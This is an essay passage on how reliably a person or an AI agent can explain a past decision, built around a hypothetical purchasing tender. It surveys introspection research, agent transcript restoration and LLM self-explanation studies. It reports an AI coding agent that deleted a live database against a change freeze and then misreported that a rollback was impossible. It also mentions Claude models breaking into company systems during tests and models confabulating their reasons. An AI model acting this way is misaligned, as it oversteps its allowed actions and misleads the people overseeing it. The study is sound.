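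People were less accurate at describing how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had weighed everything or relied on a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% identified their method completely correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked them about it straight afterwards. The manager had no such instruction, and the lawyer asked about the decision eight months later.

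People can have this advantage over outsiders without observing their own reasons directly. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) defends the theory that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people, but with extra evidence, such as our own inner speech and mental images. Someone who remembers muttering "that kitchen is tiny" has a clue that no outsider has. The lawyer needn't decide whether the manager observes or interprets their own reasons, since either way the manager may know something that is not in the file.

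The manager is most likely to be right about a reason that was prominent at the time and had few plausible rivals. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected accurate reports in such cases, and also from people who had learned explicit rules for a decision. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, can state with at least some accuracy how much weight they give to different indicators, because their training covers it. If the firm's purchasing policy says how to weigh price against references, the manager can probably report that she followed it. But the lawyer could read the policy instead, and he would learn little from her report about how she handled whatever the policy left open.

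Self-reports are less accurate when an influence seems too trivial or irrelevant to be a reason. Nisbett and Wilson's examples include the order in which people examine things, contrasts between neighbouring options, and events that did not happen. A bid of £440,000 may have looked moderate because it lay between £400,000 and £470,000. The cheapest contractor may have lost because nobody there returned a phone call. The manager is unlikely to volunteer either explanation. Nisbett and Wilson also expected stated reasons to become more stereotyped as time passed.

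### Why "why" is a poor question

Questions can make a witness's account less accurate. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who heard that the cars had "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles an hour on average, while those who heard "contacted" estimated 31.8. In a second experiment, they asked students a week later whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 32% of those who had heard "smashed" said there had been some, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit" and 12% of those who had not been asked about speed.

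Those students were recalling events, but suggestion also affects what people say about their reasons. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but when the experimenter apologised for it and asked whether it had affected them, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. About a third of the students who had memorised word pairs agreed, once somebody suggested it, that the pairs had probably influenced them. For some words, though, far more people claimed to have been influenced than could have been. If the lawyer asks whether the reference put the manager off, a "yes" will be worth much less than if the manager had given that reason unprompted.

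People who review failures in computer systems are wary of asking "why", even when the question doesn't suggest an answer, as in "Why did you reject the cheapest bid?" *Why you can't just ask "why"*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, compares the problem with attempts in the 1980s to build "expert systems". Programmers asked specialists, such as doctors, for the rules they followed and wrote those rules into software, which never performed as well as the specialists. According to the post, experts mostly recognise patterns from earlier cases, and the doctors had sincerely made up rules because somebody asked for them.

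An engineer who has just repaired a failed system may do the same. Asking why they took an action invites a justification, which a competent person can construct on the spot. The post therefore recommends asking engineers what they were doing when the alarm went off, where they looked first, what they saw, what they did next and whether they had seen anything like it before. The reviewer then works out the reasons from the answers.

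Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested similar advice by repeating the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons as before. After the other swap, he left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. He asked the student to return in imagination to the moment when the two faces appeared and describe what happened next, without ever asking "why". Whenever the student began to justify the choice or generalise, he steered the conversation back to that moment.

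After the long interview, the students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%), either when they turned the photograph over or in the questioning that followed. Without the interview, they detected 16 of 48 (33%). The interview made them wait far longer before seeing the swapped face, so one would have expected them to do worse after it. Petitmengin and colleagues suspect that people asked "why" comment on the picture in their hand without trying to recall the choice.

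The sample was small, and the article gives 24 long interviews in one place and 25 in another. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong and could have hinted at it, although the researchers checked the recordings for suggestions about the faces. A more basic limit is that the experiment tested only whether students remembered which face they had chosen. In the interviews, students also described in detail how they chose. One imagined laying one face over the other like tracing paper, and others asked themselves whom they would rather talk to. The researchers argue that these descriptions are reliable because the students remembered their choices reliably, but a student could remember the right face and still be wrong about what made it attractive.

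Police forces have a better-tested method that also begins by taking the witness back. Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again and to report everything, however trivial, without interruption. The witness may then go through events in a different order or from another person's position. In a 1999 meta-analysis of several dozen experiments, Günter Köhnken and colleagues found that cognitive interviews produced many more correct details than ordinary ones, with a small increase in errors. The share of details that were correct was only slightly higher, at about 85% against 82%. The experiments tested witnesses' memory of what they saw, usually a film or a staged event, and not of what they were thinking.

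The critical decision method is closer to what the lawyer needs. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying how experienced fire commanders make decisions. The commander first tells the story of one difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewer then draws up a timeline with him and marks the points where he could have acted differently. At each point the interviewer asks what he could see and hear, what he expected to happen, which other actions he considered and which earlier fires the incident reminded him of. The last questions are hypothetical, such as what he would have done if the smoke had been a different colour.

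The hypothetical questions don't test what caused a decision, because a manager who says what she would have done about a glowing reference is only predicting her own behaviour, and people can get this wrong. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, readers of an extract from a novel predicted that two extra passages would have increased its emotional impact, but the passages made no detectable difference to people who read them. Klein's method is better at finding out what a commander noticed, because the interviewer can check some of that against radio recordings or other people's accounts.

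The lawyer should begin the manager's interview without showing her the file, so that she can't take her reasons from it, as the students took theirs from the photograph. He can ask where she was when the bids arrived, which one she opened first, what she did next and what she said to the colleagues she consulted. If she remembers ringing a former customer of the cheapest contractor on the second morning, the firm's phone records may confirm the call, which would be evidence that she was worried about reliability before she chose. He should show her the file only after these questions, and note which reasons she had already given and which she added after reading it.

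The lawyer can also compare the weights the manager claims to give to price, references and completion dates with her decisions on other tenders. Morris's team had 100 choices from each person, but few managers award that many refrigeration contracts, so he may learn only whether she usually avoids the lowest bid. A buyer from another firm can also read the same file and write down a guess at her reasons. If that buyer could have written everything in the manager's account, the lawyer still has little evidence of what she was thinking.

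## What is left of an AI agent after its task, and can it be called back?

The lawyer can question the manager only as she is now, after eight months of other work and two breakdowns. The purchasing agent's run ended with the award letter, but if somebody kept the right files, he can question it as it was on the afternoon of the award. In practice the files are often incomplete or in a form he can't use.

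### Rebuilding an earlier state

The intermediate results an instance works from depend only on the fixed weights and the text so far. Randomness comes from sampling, the step in which the software chooses each token. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post about work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes how the software turns the model's output into probabilities and picks the next token at random according to them.

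So if someone inserts a question q after step t of a task, the model draws its answer from the distribution

p(answer | text up to t, q)

where the bar means "given" and the weights are fixed. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

This expression doesn't depend on the date or on whether the original run is still going. Anyone who has the weights and the full text up to t can compute the same distribution eight months later, apart from small numerical differences. They get answers that the agent might have given if somebody had interrupted it at step t. Asking the question doesn't change the earlier state, because each stored result depends only on the text up to its own position. A person can't be questioned this way. Nobody recorded the manager's state of mind that afternoon, her brain has changed since, and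 questions can alter what she remembers.

AI developers' services already rebuild instances this way during ordinary conversations. OpenAI tells customers who manage their own conversation history to send the model's previous output back with each new message. Anthropic offers to cache the model's intermediate results for five minutes or an hour to save work, and otherwise recomputes them. An agent resumed after eight months is therefore in much the same position as one resumed after a couple of hours.

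Anthropic questioned its own models when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Its researchers cut a transcript at a point of interest, added a human message asking about the situation, and sampled the model's response.

### Interviewing a restored instance

The lawyer can choose when the interview takes place. If he restores the agent just after it wrote the award letter, its text contains nothing about the breakdowns, so it can't adjust its account to fit them, as the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study adjusted their forecasts. He also has to keep the outcome out of his question, because asking "Why did you overlook the risk of a breakdown?" would reveal it.

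He can also question the agent at several points, as Anthropic did with one of its transcripts. If the agent favoured the cheapest bid until the summary about references arrived, and the middle bid from then on, he would learn when its stated preference changed, which he could hardly learn from the manager. But before the decision, the agent can only predict what it will choose. Afterwards, its text includes the approval note, and it may just elaborate on "overall value".

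Each restored instance starts from the same text, with no trace of earlier interviews. It doesn't tire, and a mistake in one interview doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next, whereas Hirst's participants tended to repeat their earlier mistakes. The lawyer can put the same question to a hundred instances. If 60 answers mention the lukewarm reference, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about five percentage points, so the true rate of mentioning it probably lies between 50% and 70%.

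However, he has only measured how often this model says "the reference" in this position, which is not the same as having a hundred witnesses. Further questioning will make the figure more precise but won't make the answer more likely to be true, because a model that tends to give a plausible but wrong reason will keep giving it.

Repetition is more useful for testing how much the wording of a question matters. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often got a different response from a pointed question such as "Are you connected to the real internet?" A leading question may spoil every later answer from a person, but with a restored instance the interviewer can try another wording on a clean copy.

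### When the reasoning trace is gone

Fully restoring the agent requires the full text. Suppose the firm kept the instructions, bids, summaries and actions, but not the reasoning trace. Call the trace r and the remaining text v. Asked a question q, the original agent would have answered from the distribution p(answer | v, r, q), but the restored instance answers from p(answer | v, q).

Two different traces could end in the same award letter and the same approval note. In one, the agent rejects the cheapest bid because of the lukewarm reference. In the other, it rejects the bid because the contractor could pass on increases in refrigerant prices. Without the trace, the restored instance has exactly the same text in both cases, so it gives the same range of answers and no question can reveal which trace the agent wrote.

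The answer may reflect the lost trace if the trace affected something that survives. For example, worries about the reference might have led the agent to send a subagent back to check it. But the answer can't contain more information about the lost trace than the remaining text does, a result called the data processing inequality in information theory.

The instance will probably give a fluent answer anyway, because it can infer several good reasons from the file. It is then much like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, who worked out what would plausibly influence a person. Its one advantage over a buyer from another firm is that it has the original agent's weights and therefore its habits.

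The lawyer can use those habits by running the agent again from just before it started reasoning about the choice. Suppose it chooses the middle bid in 80 of 100 reruns, and the reference is the deciding factor in its reasoning in 60 of those 80. If he trusts such reasoning, he can estimate a 75% chance that the reference was also the deciding factor in the lost trace. He has learned how this agent usually decides, as an investigator might have learned from John Dean how the White House usually worked. But if he concludes that the reference decided this tender, he still has a one in four chance of being wrong.

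### Reasoning that the customer can't read

Firms that use the leading commercial services don't receive the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers, no setting returns it. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models leave the reasoning field empty unless the customer asks for one. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its customers also see no raw reasoning and get summaries only on request. A wholesaler that accepted the default settings would probably have no readable reasoning in its logs.

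OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception. OpenAI has published their weights, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that whoever runs them can access the raw reasoning. A firm that used one could keep its own copy of the weights and the complete text.

Otherwise, the customer may still hold the reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy with each block of reasoning. When the customer sends it back, Anthropic's server decrypts it and can give the original reasoning to the model. So the lawyer may have a record that nobody at the firm can read, but that a restored instance can use to answer his questions. This can go wrong in several ways.

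Older Claude models keep reasoning only for the current turn, which includes all the model's actions until it finishes its response. When the user sends a new message, the service removes the earlier reasoning from the context. On these models, sending the lawyer's question would cause the service to remove the reasoning he was asking about. Opus models since Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet models since Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep earlier reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also shows its service discarding reasoning between turns, though the company now lets developers carry it forward on models that support this.

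For some recent Claude models, the service also checks whether anyone has changed the conversation. Anthropic says this is to stop people replaying reasoning under different and possibly hostile instructions. Adding a message at the end is allowed, so the lawyer should be able to cut the transcript after step t and ask his question there. But if he changes the system prompt, the list of tools or any earlier message, the encrypted reasoning after the change becomes invalid, and the service either rejects the request or drops that reasoning. He therefore can't run the experiment of replacing the lukewarm reference with a glowing one and leaving everything else as it was. Anthropic was able to edit the transcripts of its own models when it investigated them, so an outside inquiry may need the developer's help.

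He also needs the right model and account, because only Claude Fable 5.2 and the related Mythos 5.2 can use reasoning that either of them produced, and only in the account where it originated or a linked one. On several models, the service may refuse a request for the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer. A lawyer who asks "What exactly did you write to yourself before you chose?" may therefore get a refusal, even though the reasoning is in the context window.

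Technical faults can cause further losses. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) warned that responses from an eight-hour period on 23 January might still cause errors if a customer moved them between cloud platforms, even after the company had fixed the fault for new requests.

### Text that drops out during the task

Compaction removes text from long tasks before they finish. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that starts automatically near the limit of the context window, writes a summary and drops everything before it. OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that OpenAI says is "not intended to be human-interpretable". OpenAI suggests leaving out everything before the latest such item to keep requests small and fast. A firm that does this and saves only its latest request would have no readable account of the earlier work.

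An agent restored from a complete log can still give a misleading account of its decision. Suppose the agent reads the warranty terms at step 20, a compaction at step 300 leaves them out, and the agent awards the contract at step 400. If the lawyer restores the agent from the full log, it will have the warranty terms in its context and may cite them as a reason, although the original agent no longer had them when it chose. The lawyer needs to restore it from the text that was in its context at step 400.

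The tools described in Anthropic's *Context editing* raise the same problem. They can remove old tool results and reasoning before a request reaches the model, while the customer's own copy keeps them. An investigator should therefore find out when compactions and edits happened, as well as what the log contains. In one 1,881-action run that Anthropic investigated, the model's answers about its situation changed abruptly after a compaction.

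However carefully the lawyer restores the main agent, he can't learn from it what a subagent left out of its summary, such as what the "concerns about reliability" were. The main agent may answer with a guess. To find out, he has to restore the subagent that read the reference, using that subagent's own transcript. Even then, no single instance had all the information about the decision, because the main agent chose the winning bid without reading the reference, and the subagent that read it had no information about which bid would win.

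The agent's tools can also introduce error. If the restored agent can still search the web, it may find news of the breakdowns, or a contractor's price list that has changed since the award. The lawyer should turn off the live tools and give the agent the stored results. If he wants it to continue past the end of the record, somebody has to supply new results. Anthropic used another Claude model to generate them, and acknowledged that such substitutes can't reproduce the original environment perfectly.

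### What it costs to keep a transcript

The provider may have deleted its copy of the transcript after 30 days, or never stored one if its agreement with the customer ruled that out. OpenAI also lets customers turn storage off for individual requests. *Requests API does not support manual context management?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the error a developer got with storage off, when the service couldn't find an earlier piece of reasoning because it hadn't kept it. If the provider keeps no copy, only the customer can preserve the transcript.

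Developers keep large numbers of their own transcripts. When Anthropic looked for further break-ins, it searched about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs and records from tests and training. It had already found a break-in in August 2026 that dated from the previous January, so the delay was almost as long as the wholesaler's.

Storage is cheap enough that cost alone can't justify deleting an important transcript. A very long transcript of five million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes, at about four characters per token and one byte per character. If a cloud company charges 2.5 US cents per gigabyte per month, storing it costs a twentieth of a cent a month, or six cents for ten years. Screenshots and attached documents could easily make it a hundred times larger, raising the ten-year cost to $6. If all of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts were five million tokens long, storing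 them would cost about $240,000 a month, but most are probably much shorter.

Saving the model's intermediate results would take far more storage than saving the text. Beckmann and Butlin's figures for Llama 3 70B imply about 82,000 stored numbers per token. At two bytes each, the numbers for five million tokens would take up about 820 gigabytes, or roughly double that with the keys the model uses to look them up. That is at least 40,000 times the size of the text. Nobody needs to keep these results, since the weights and the text are enough to recompute them.

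Questioning the agent also costs more than storing its transcript. If a provider charges $5 per million tokens of text the model reads, one question at the end of a 200,000-token context costs $1. A hundred questions cost $100, unless the provider charges less for rereading the same text. This is still cheap compared with a lawyer's fees. Privacy is a better reason than cost to delete the transcript, because a transcript of the tender would contain a competitor's prices and what a referee said in confidence.

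### Retired and changed models

Calling an agent back requires the model's weights as well as the saved text. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and according to its *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, whose full name includes the date 5 August 2025, on 5 August 2026. It has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, for retirement on 30 November 2026. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5.1, dated 13 November 2025, on 1 April 2027.

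At that pace, the wholesaler's lawyer could probably still access the model if it was new when the firm used it, but a public inquiry that took the usual three years probably couldn't. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer, so a model that Anthropic has retired from its own service may still be available through them.

A model can be retired without being destroyed. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

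The promise makes it possible to restore the model later, but it gives outsiders no right to have that done. An inquiry would still have to persuade or compel Anthropic to run the old model. It would also need a saved transcript, and if the reasoning was encrypted, Anthropic would still have to be able to decrypt it.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and preserve the transcript. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who had become attached to particular models. Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic made an exception and kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers.

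In its retirement interviews, Anthropic asks a model about its development and use, and what it would like for future models. These interviews can't replace questioning an agent about a particular decision, because an instance without the wholesaler's transcript has no information about the tender, whenever it is interviewed.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. A name that includes a date usually refers to one fixed version, but a name such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" can refer to different versions over time. If the wholesaler's log contains only the second kind of name, the lawyer may question a different model without realising it. The log should therefore identify the exact version behind each response, especially if the service switched models partway through the task.

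### The same question, slightly different numbers

Even with the right weights and the full text, a restored instance may not give the same answer twice, most obviously because of sampling. Developers used to be able to reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the software favour the most probable tokens, but Anthropic's recent models reject any request that changes the setting.

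The same request can get different answers even when the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that identical requests get different answers mainly because batch size varies with the load on the server.

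Morph, a company that sells AI software for editing code, reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 matched after engineers made the calculations independent of batch size. Morph estimates that full determinism takes about 34% more computing.

This matters a lot to someone who wants to replay the whole task, because one different token early on can lead the agent to open another document, and the new run may soon have little in common with the old one. It matters much less for an interview, because the software reads the recorded words instead of generating them again, so errors can't build up through the earlier text. The lawyer gets answers from almost the same distribution, and he can ask repeatedly to see how much they vary.

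### From the original session to an outside reader

"Asking the AI" can therefore mean questioning systems that differ in what text they have and whether they share the original agent's weights.

| Witness | What it works from | What it can know | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original session, still open | The original weights and everything now in the context window | What the agent did and read, and its reasoning if the service keeps it | Text lost to compaction; a view from before the outcome, if someone has since told it what happened |
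| Restored instance with the full text | The original weights and the text as it stood at step t, including the reasoning trace | Everything the agent had in view at step t | Anything the subagents left out of their summaries |
| Restored instance without the reasoning trace | The original weights and the rest of the text | The facts, actions and results | Which of several plausible reasons the trace contained, unless the remaining text shows it |
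| Instance restored from a compacted context | The original weights, a summary and whatever followed it | The later work and the points in the summary | Earlier details that the summary omitted |
| Fresh instance of the same model | The original weights and the formal papers | What an agent with the same habits would probably choose | Everything about the run that is not in the papers |
| A different model reading the file | Other weights and whatever record survives | What a careful outsider could learn from that record | The original agent's habits and internal state |

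If the wholesaler kept only the formal papers, the lawyer can question only the last two. He may not notice the difference, since a fresh instance may say "I rejected the cheapest bid because of the reference" just as readily as a restored one. Before relying on the answer, he should find out exactly what text was in the instance's context.

If the complete transcript survives in readable form, a person or a different model can learn the same facts from it as a restored instance of the agent can. The restored instance also has the internal state that the original weights produce from that text, but this makes it a better source on the agent's reasons only if the model can report on that state accurately.

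## When a model is asked why it acted, does it report its reasons or invent them?

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted his live database. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, SFist (2025) reported. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In fact, the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about how to recover data. The Stack noted that Replit's own guide lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. But the guide describes a rollback of the "development environment", and this was a production database, so even a careful reader might have wrongly concluded that a rollback would not work.

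When Lemkin pressed the agent, it also wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and had "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin could check the claim about the rollback by trying one, but he couldn't check the claim about panic that way. A junior engineer who had wiped a database might well say the same thing, and a model trained on human writing could produce that confession whether or not anything like panic had affected its actions.

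### Is an explanation just more output?

Advait Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that nobody should treat such answers as explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model produces the explanation just as it produced the output, one token at a time. A real explanation would have to draw on whatever led to the output, such as the training data, the weights or the model's activations (its intermediate results). Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

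One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and named legal databases where he could find it. An agent's account of its reasons is harder to check than a legal citation, because no database records those reasons.

Sarkar's argument depends on the model having no access to its earlier activations, but an agent restored with its full text does have access to them. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layer below it computed for every earlier token. A restored instance writing E can therefore use the activations that produced O, which the software has recomputed.

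A model may not make good use of its earlier activations when it explains itself. A result that first appears in the last few layers can reach only those layers when the model processes later tokens, which leaves little computation for putting it into words. Training may not help, because people who rate a model's explanations can tell whether they are plausible but usually not whether they match the activations.

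Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, are less troubled by this. Writing for Warwick Business School, they point out that people also make up reasons without realising it, and that we cope by testing one another's explanations. They would question AI systems the same way, by asking for justifications, pointing out contradictions, checking whether related answers agree and asking what the system would say if an assumption changed. They admit that a capable system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable.

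Checks for consistency are the least useful of these to the wholesaler's lawyer, since a restored instance can be consistently wrong. Asking what would have happened if something had been different is more promising, because with an agent he can change that thing, rerun the decision and compare the result with the agent's answer. In most of the experiments that follow, researchers similarly create or measure the cause of a model's behaviour and compare it with what the model reports.

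### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it adds 36 and 59. Two parallel paths produce the answer, 95. One estimates the total and the other works out its last digit. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

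Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. If so, its mistake resembles that of the students who said they had thought of Tide because it was the best-known detergent, in that both gave the explanation anybody would give. However, "How did you work that out?" is slightly ambiguous, since it can be a request for a method that the listener could follow. The tracing technique also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

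The same study may help explain why a model gives a reason when it has none to report. By default, a circuit in Claude promotes the reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. Features that respond to well-known names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress this circuit. Claude declined to answer a question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, but claimed that he played chess when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features. Anthropic found that Claude can also make up an answer without this intervention, when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

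A question about the tender might have a similar effect, since the agent's context includes the contractors, prices and award letter and lacks only the reason. This is only a guess, because Anthropic's researchers didn't test questions like this.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did test whether a model can tell what influenced its answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they gave the small open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", picking the letter at random. They ran each question with and without the hint to see whether it changed the model's answer, and they chose the questions so that it did about half the time.

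They then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. The model correctly predicted the answer it would give without the hint 96.4% of the time when the hint had made no difference, but only 10.3% of the time when the hint had changed its answer. It was about as poor at recognizing the hint's influence as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were at recognizing the influence of the stockings' position.

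This result should worry anyone investigating a tender. If the winning contractor had called itself "the natural choice for food businesses" in its bid, the phrase might have swayed the purchasing agent in the same way, but the agent would probably cite the warranty when asked why it chose that bid.

### Preferences that training put there

Models do better when the question is about their general preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, the researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condominiums, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights, w₁ to w₅, between −100 and +100. They scored an option as

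w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of one attribute on a standard scale. The character always chose the option with the higher score. The models saw 50 choices by each character, but never the weights.

The researchers gave the models new pairs to choose between and calculated which weights would best account for the choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and state how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without saying what they would choose. The stated weights correlated with those the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

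The models couldn't have worked out the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were in other conversations. They couldn't have used common sense either, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't had the training, the answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models were using. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the trained models had some self-knowledge, because they did better than a well-informed outsider.

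The models still did worse than the people choosing homes in Morris's study, whose average correlation was 0.80 or more. The comparison is rough because the people were describing their own tastes, while the models were describing tastes that training had just given them. The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models more accurate about preferences they had before the experiment.

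The lawyer could ask the purchasing agent a similar question. Even a fresh instance with no record of the tender might give useful information about how heavily it generally weighs price against references. That would be evidence of its habits rather than of what decided this tender, and *Self-Interpretability* didn't test reports about single decisions.

Dillon Plunkett, one of the same researchers, later helped repeat the experiment on open models, whose internal workings outsiders can study. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Models of every size learned to choose as their characters would, with correlations of around 0.9. But after training, only the largest showed signs of reporting its new preferences accurately. Two of the smaller models tended to report the opposite of what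 they did.

The ability to report accurately also developed later than the ability to choose well. After 1,000 steps of training, one version of the largest model was already choosing well (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (about 0.25). By 3,000 steps, that correlation had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything, while its choices had improved only a little (0.92). Someone who judged the two versions by their choices would have thought them nearly equally good, and might have trusted the earlier version's reports.

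The researchers suspect that the difference depends on which layers store what the model has learned. When they removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, the accurate version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. A middle-sized model also couldn't report its preferences after they trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 instead. One would expect this if a preference stored too close to the final layer comes too late for the model to put it into words.

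Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones without checking their answers. They made 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

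This is evidence that the accurate reports came partly from the same source as the choices and weren't right by coincidence. An investigator can't yet use it to check an individual answer from a purchasing agent, because it is a difference between averages in a specially built experiment and the test requires access to the model's weights.

Before the training, all but the smallest model were already better than chance at describing how they chose. The researchers think the models used common sense both to choose and to describe their choices. Much ordinary purchasing probably also relies on common sense, so an agent's account of a purchase may be correct and still add nothing to what an outsider could guess.

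### Is a model the best witness to itself?

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models to predict the same responses. Each model predicted itself better than the others did. But the researchers acknowledged that a model could do this by working out its response and then describing it. Likewise, the manager could imagine a cheap bid and predict that she would reject it, without learning why she rejects cheap bids.

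Song and colleagues offered a different reason for doubt in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models on pairs of slightly different sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here." They measured each model's preference directly, from the probability it assigned to each sentence, and also asked it to judge the sentences, using eight wordings of the question. They excluded pairs that nearly every model answered alike, which left 294.

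If models had special knowledge of their own grammar, model A's stated judgments should match A's probabilities better than they match those of a model B that is nearly identical to A. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, which allowed a strict test. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's judgments did match its own probabilities, but only as well as expected given that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model.

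Another kind of experiment appeared to show that models can read their own activations. Researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some labelled examples, the model learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated this with two versions of Llama 3.1 and gave the same task to simple classifiers that could use only the words of the sentences. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues also scrambled the labels used to define the groups, so that the groups no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy then dropped almost to what they would have got by always guessing the more common label.

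The clearest advantage for self-reports comes from a specially trained model. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on examples of how hints had changed the original model's answers. They gave the same training to Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, and tested both on new questions. They counted an explanation as correct only if it predicted whether the original's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be.

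| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Completely correct explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% |

Both models learned a great deal from the training, but Qwen3-8B ended up 25 percentage points ahead of Llama at explaining its own answers. It was also better at predicting what would happen if researchers altered the original model's activations, though by a smaller margin (64% to 54%).

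The advantage seems to come at least partly from similarity, as Song's results suggest. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent. The previous version, Llama-3-8B, scored 77 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B's own score of 76. A less closely related model of the same size scored 70. If the purchasing agent's model has been retired, a closely related model with similar training might be a reasonable substitute, though nobody has tested this with reasons for a decision.

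A wholesaler using a commercial model is unlikely to benefit from such training unless the developer provides it. Training also changes the model's weights, so the trained explainer is not strictly the model that made the decision. Its account is more like that of a close colleague who has studied many of the decider's past choices. Li and colleagues warn that anyone using such explanations when the stakes are high must check them by more rigorous methods.

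### Words put in a model's mouth

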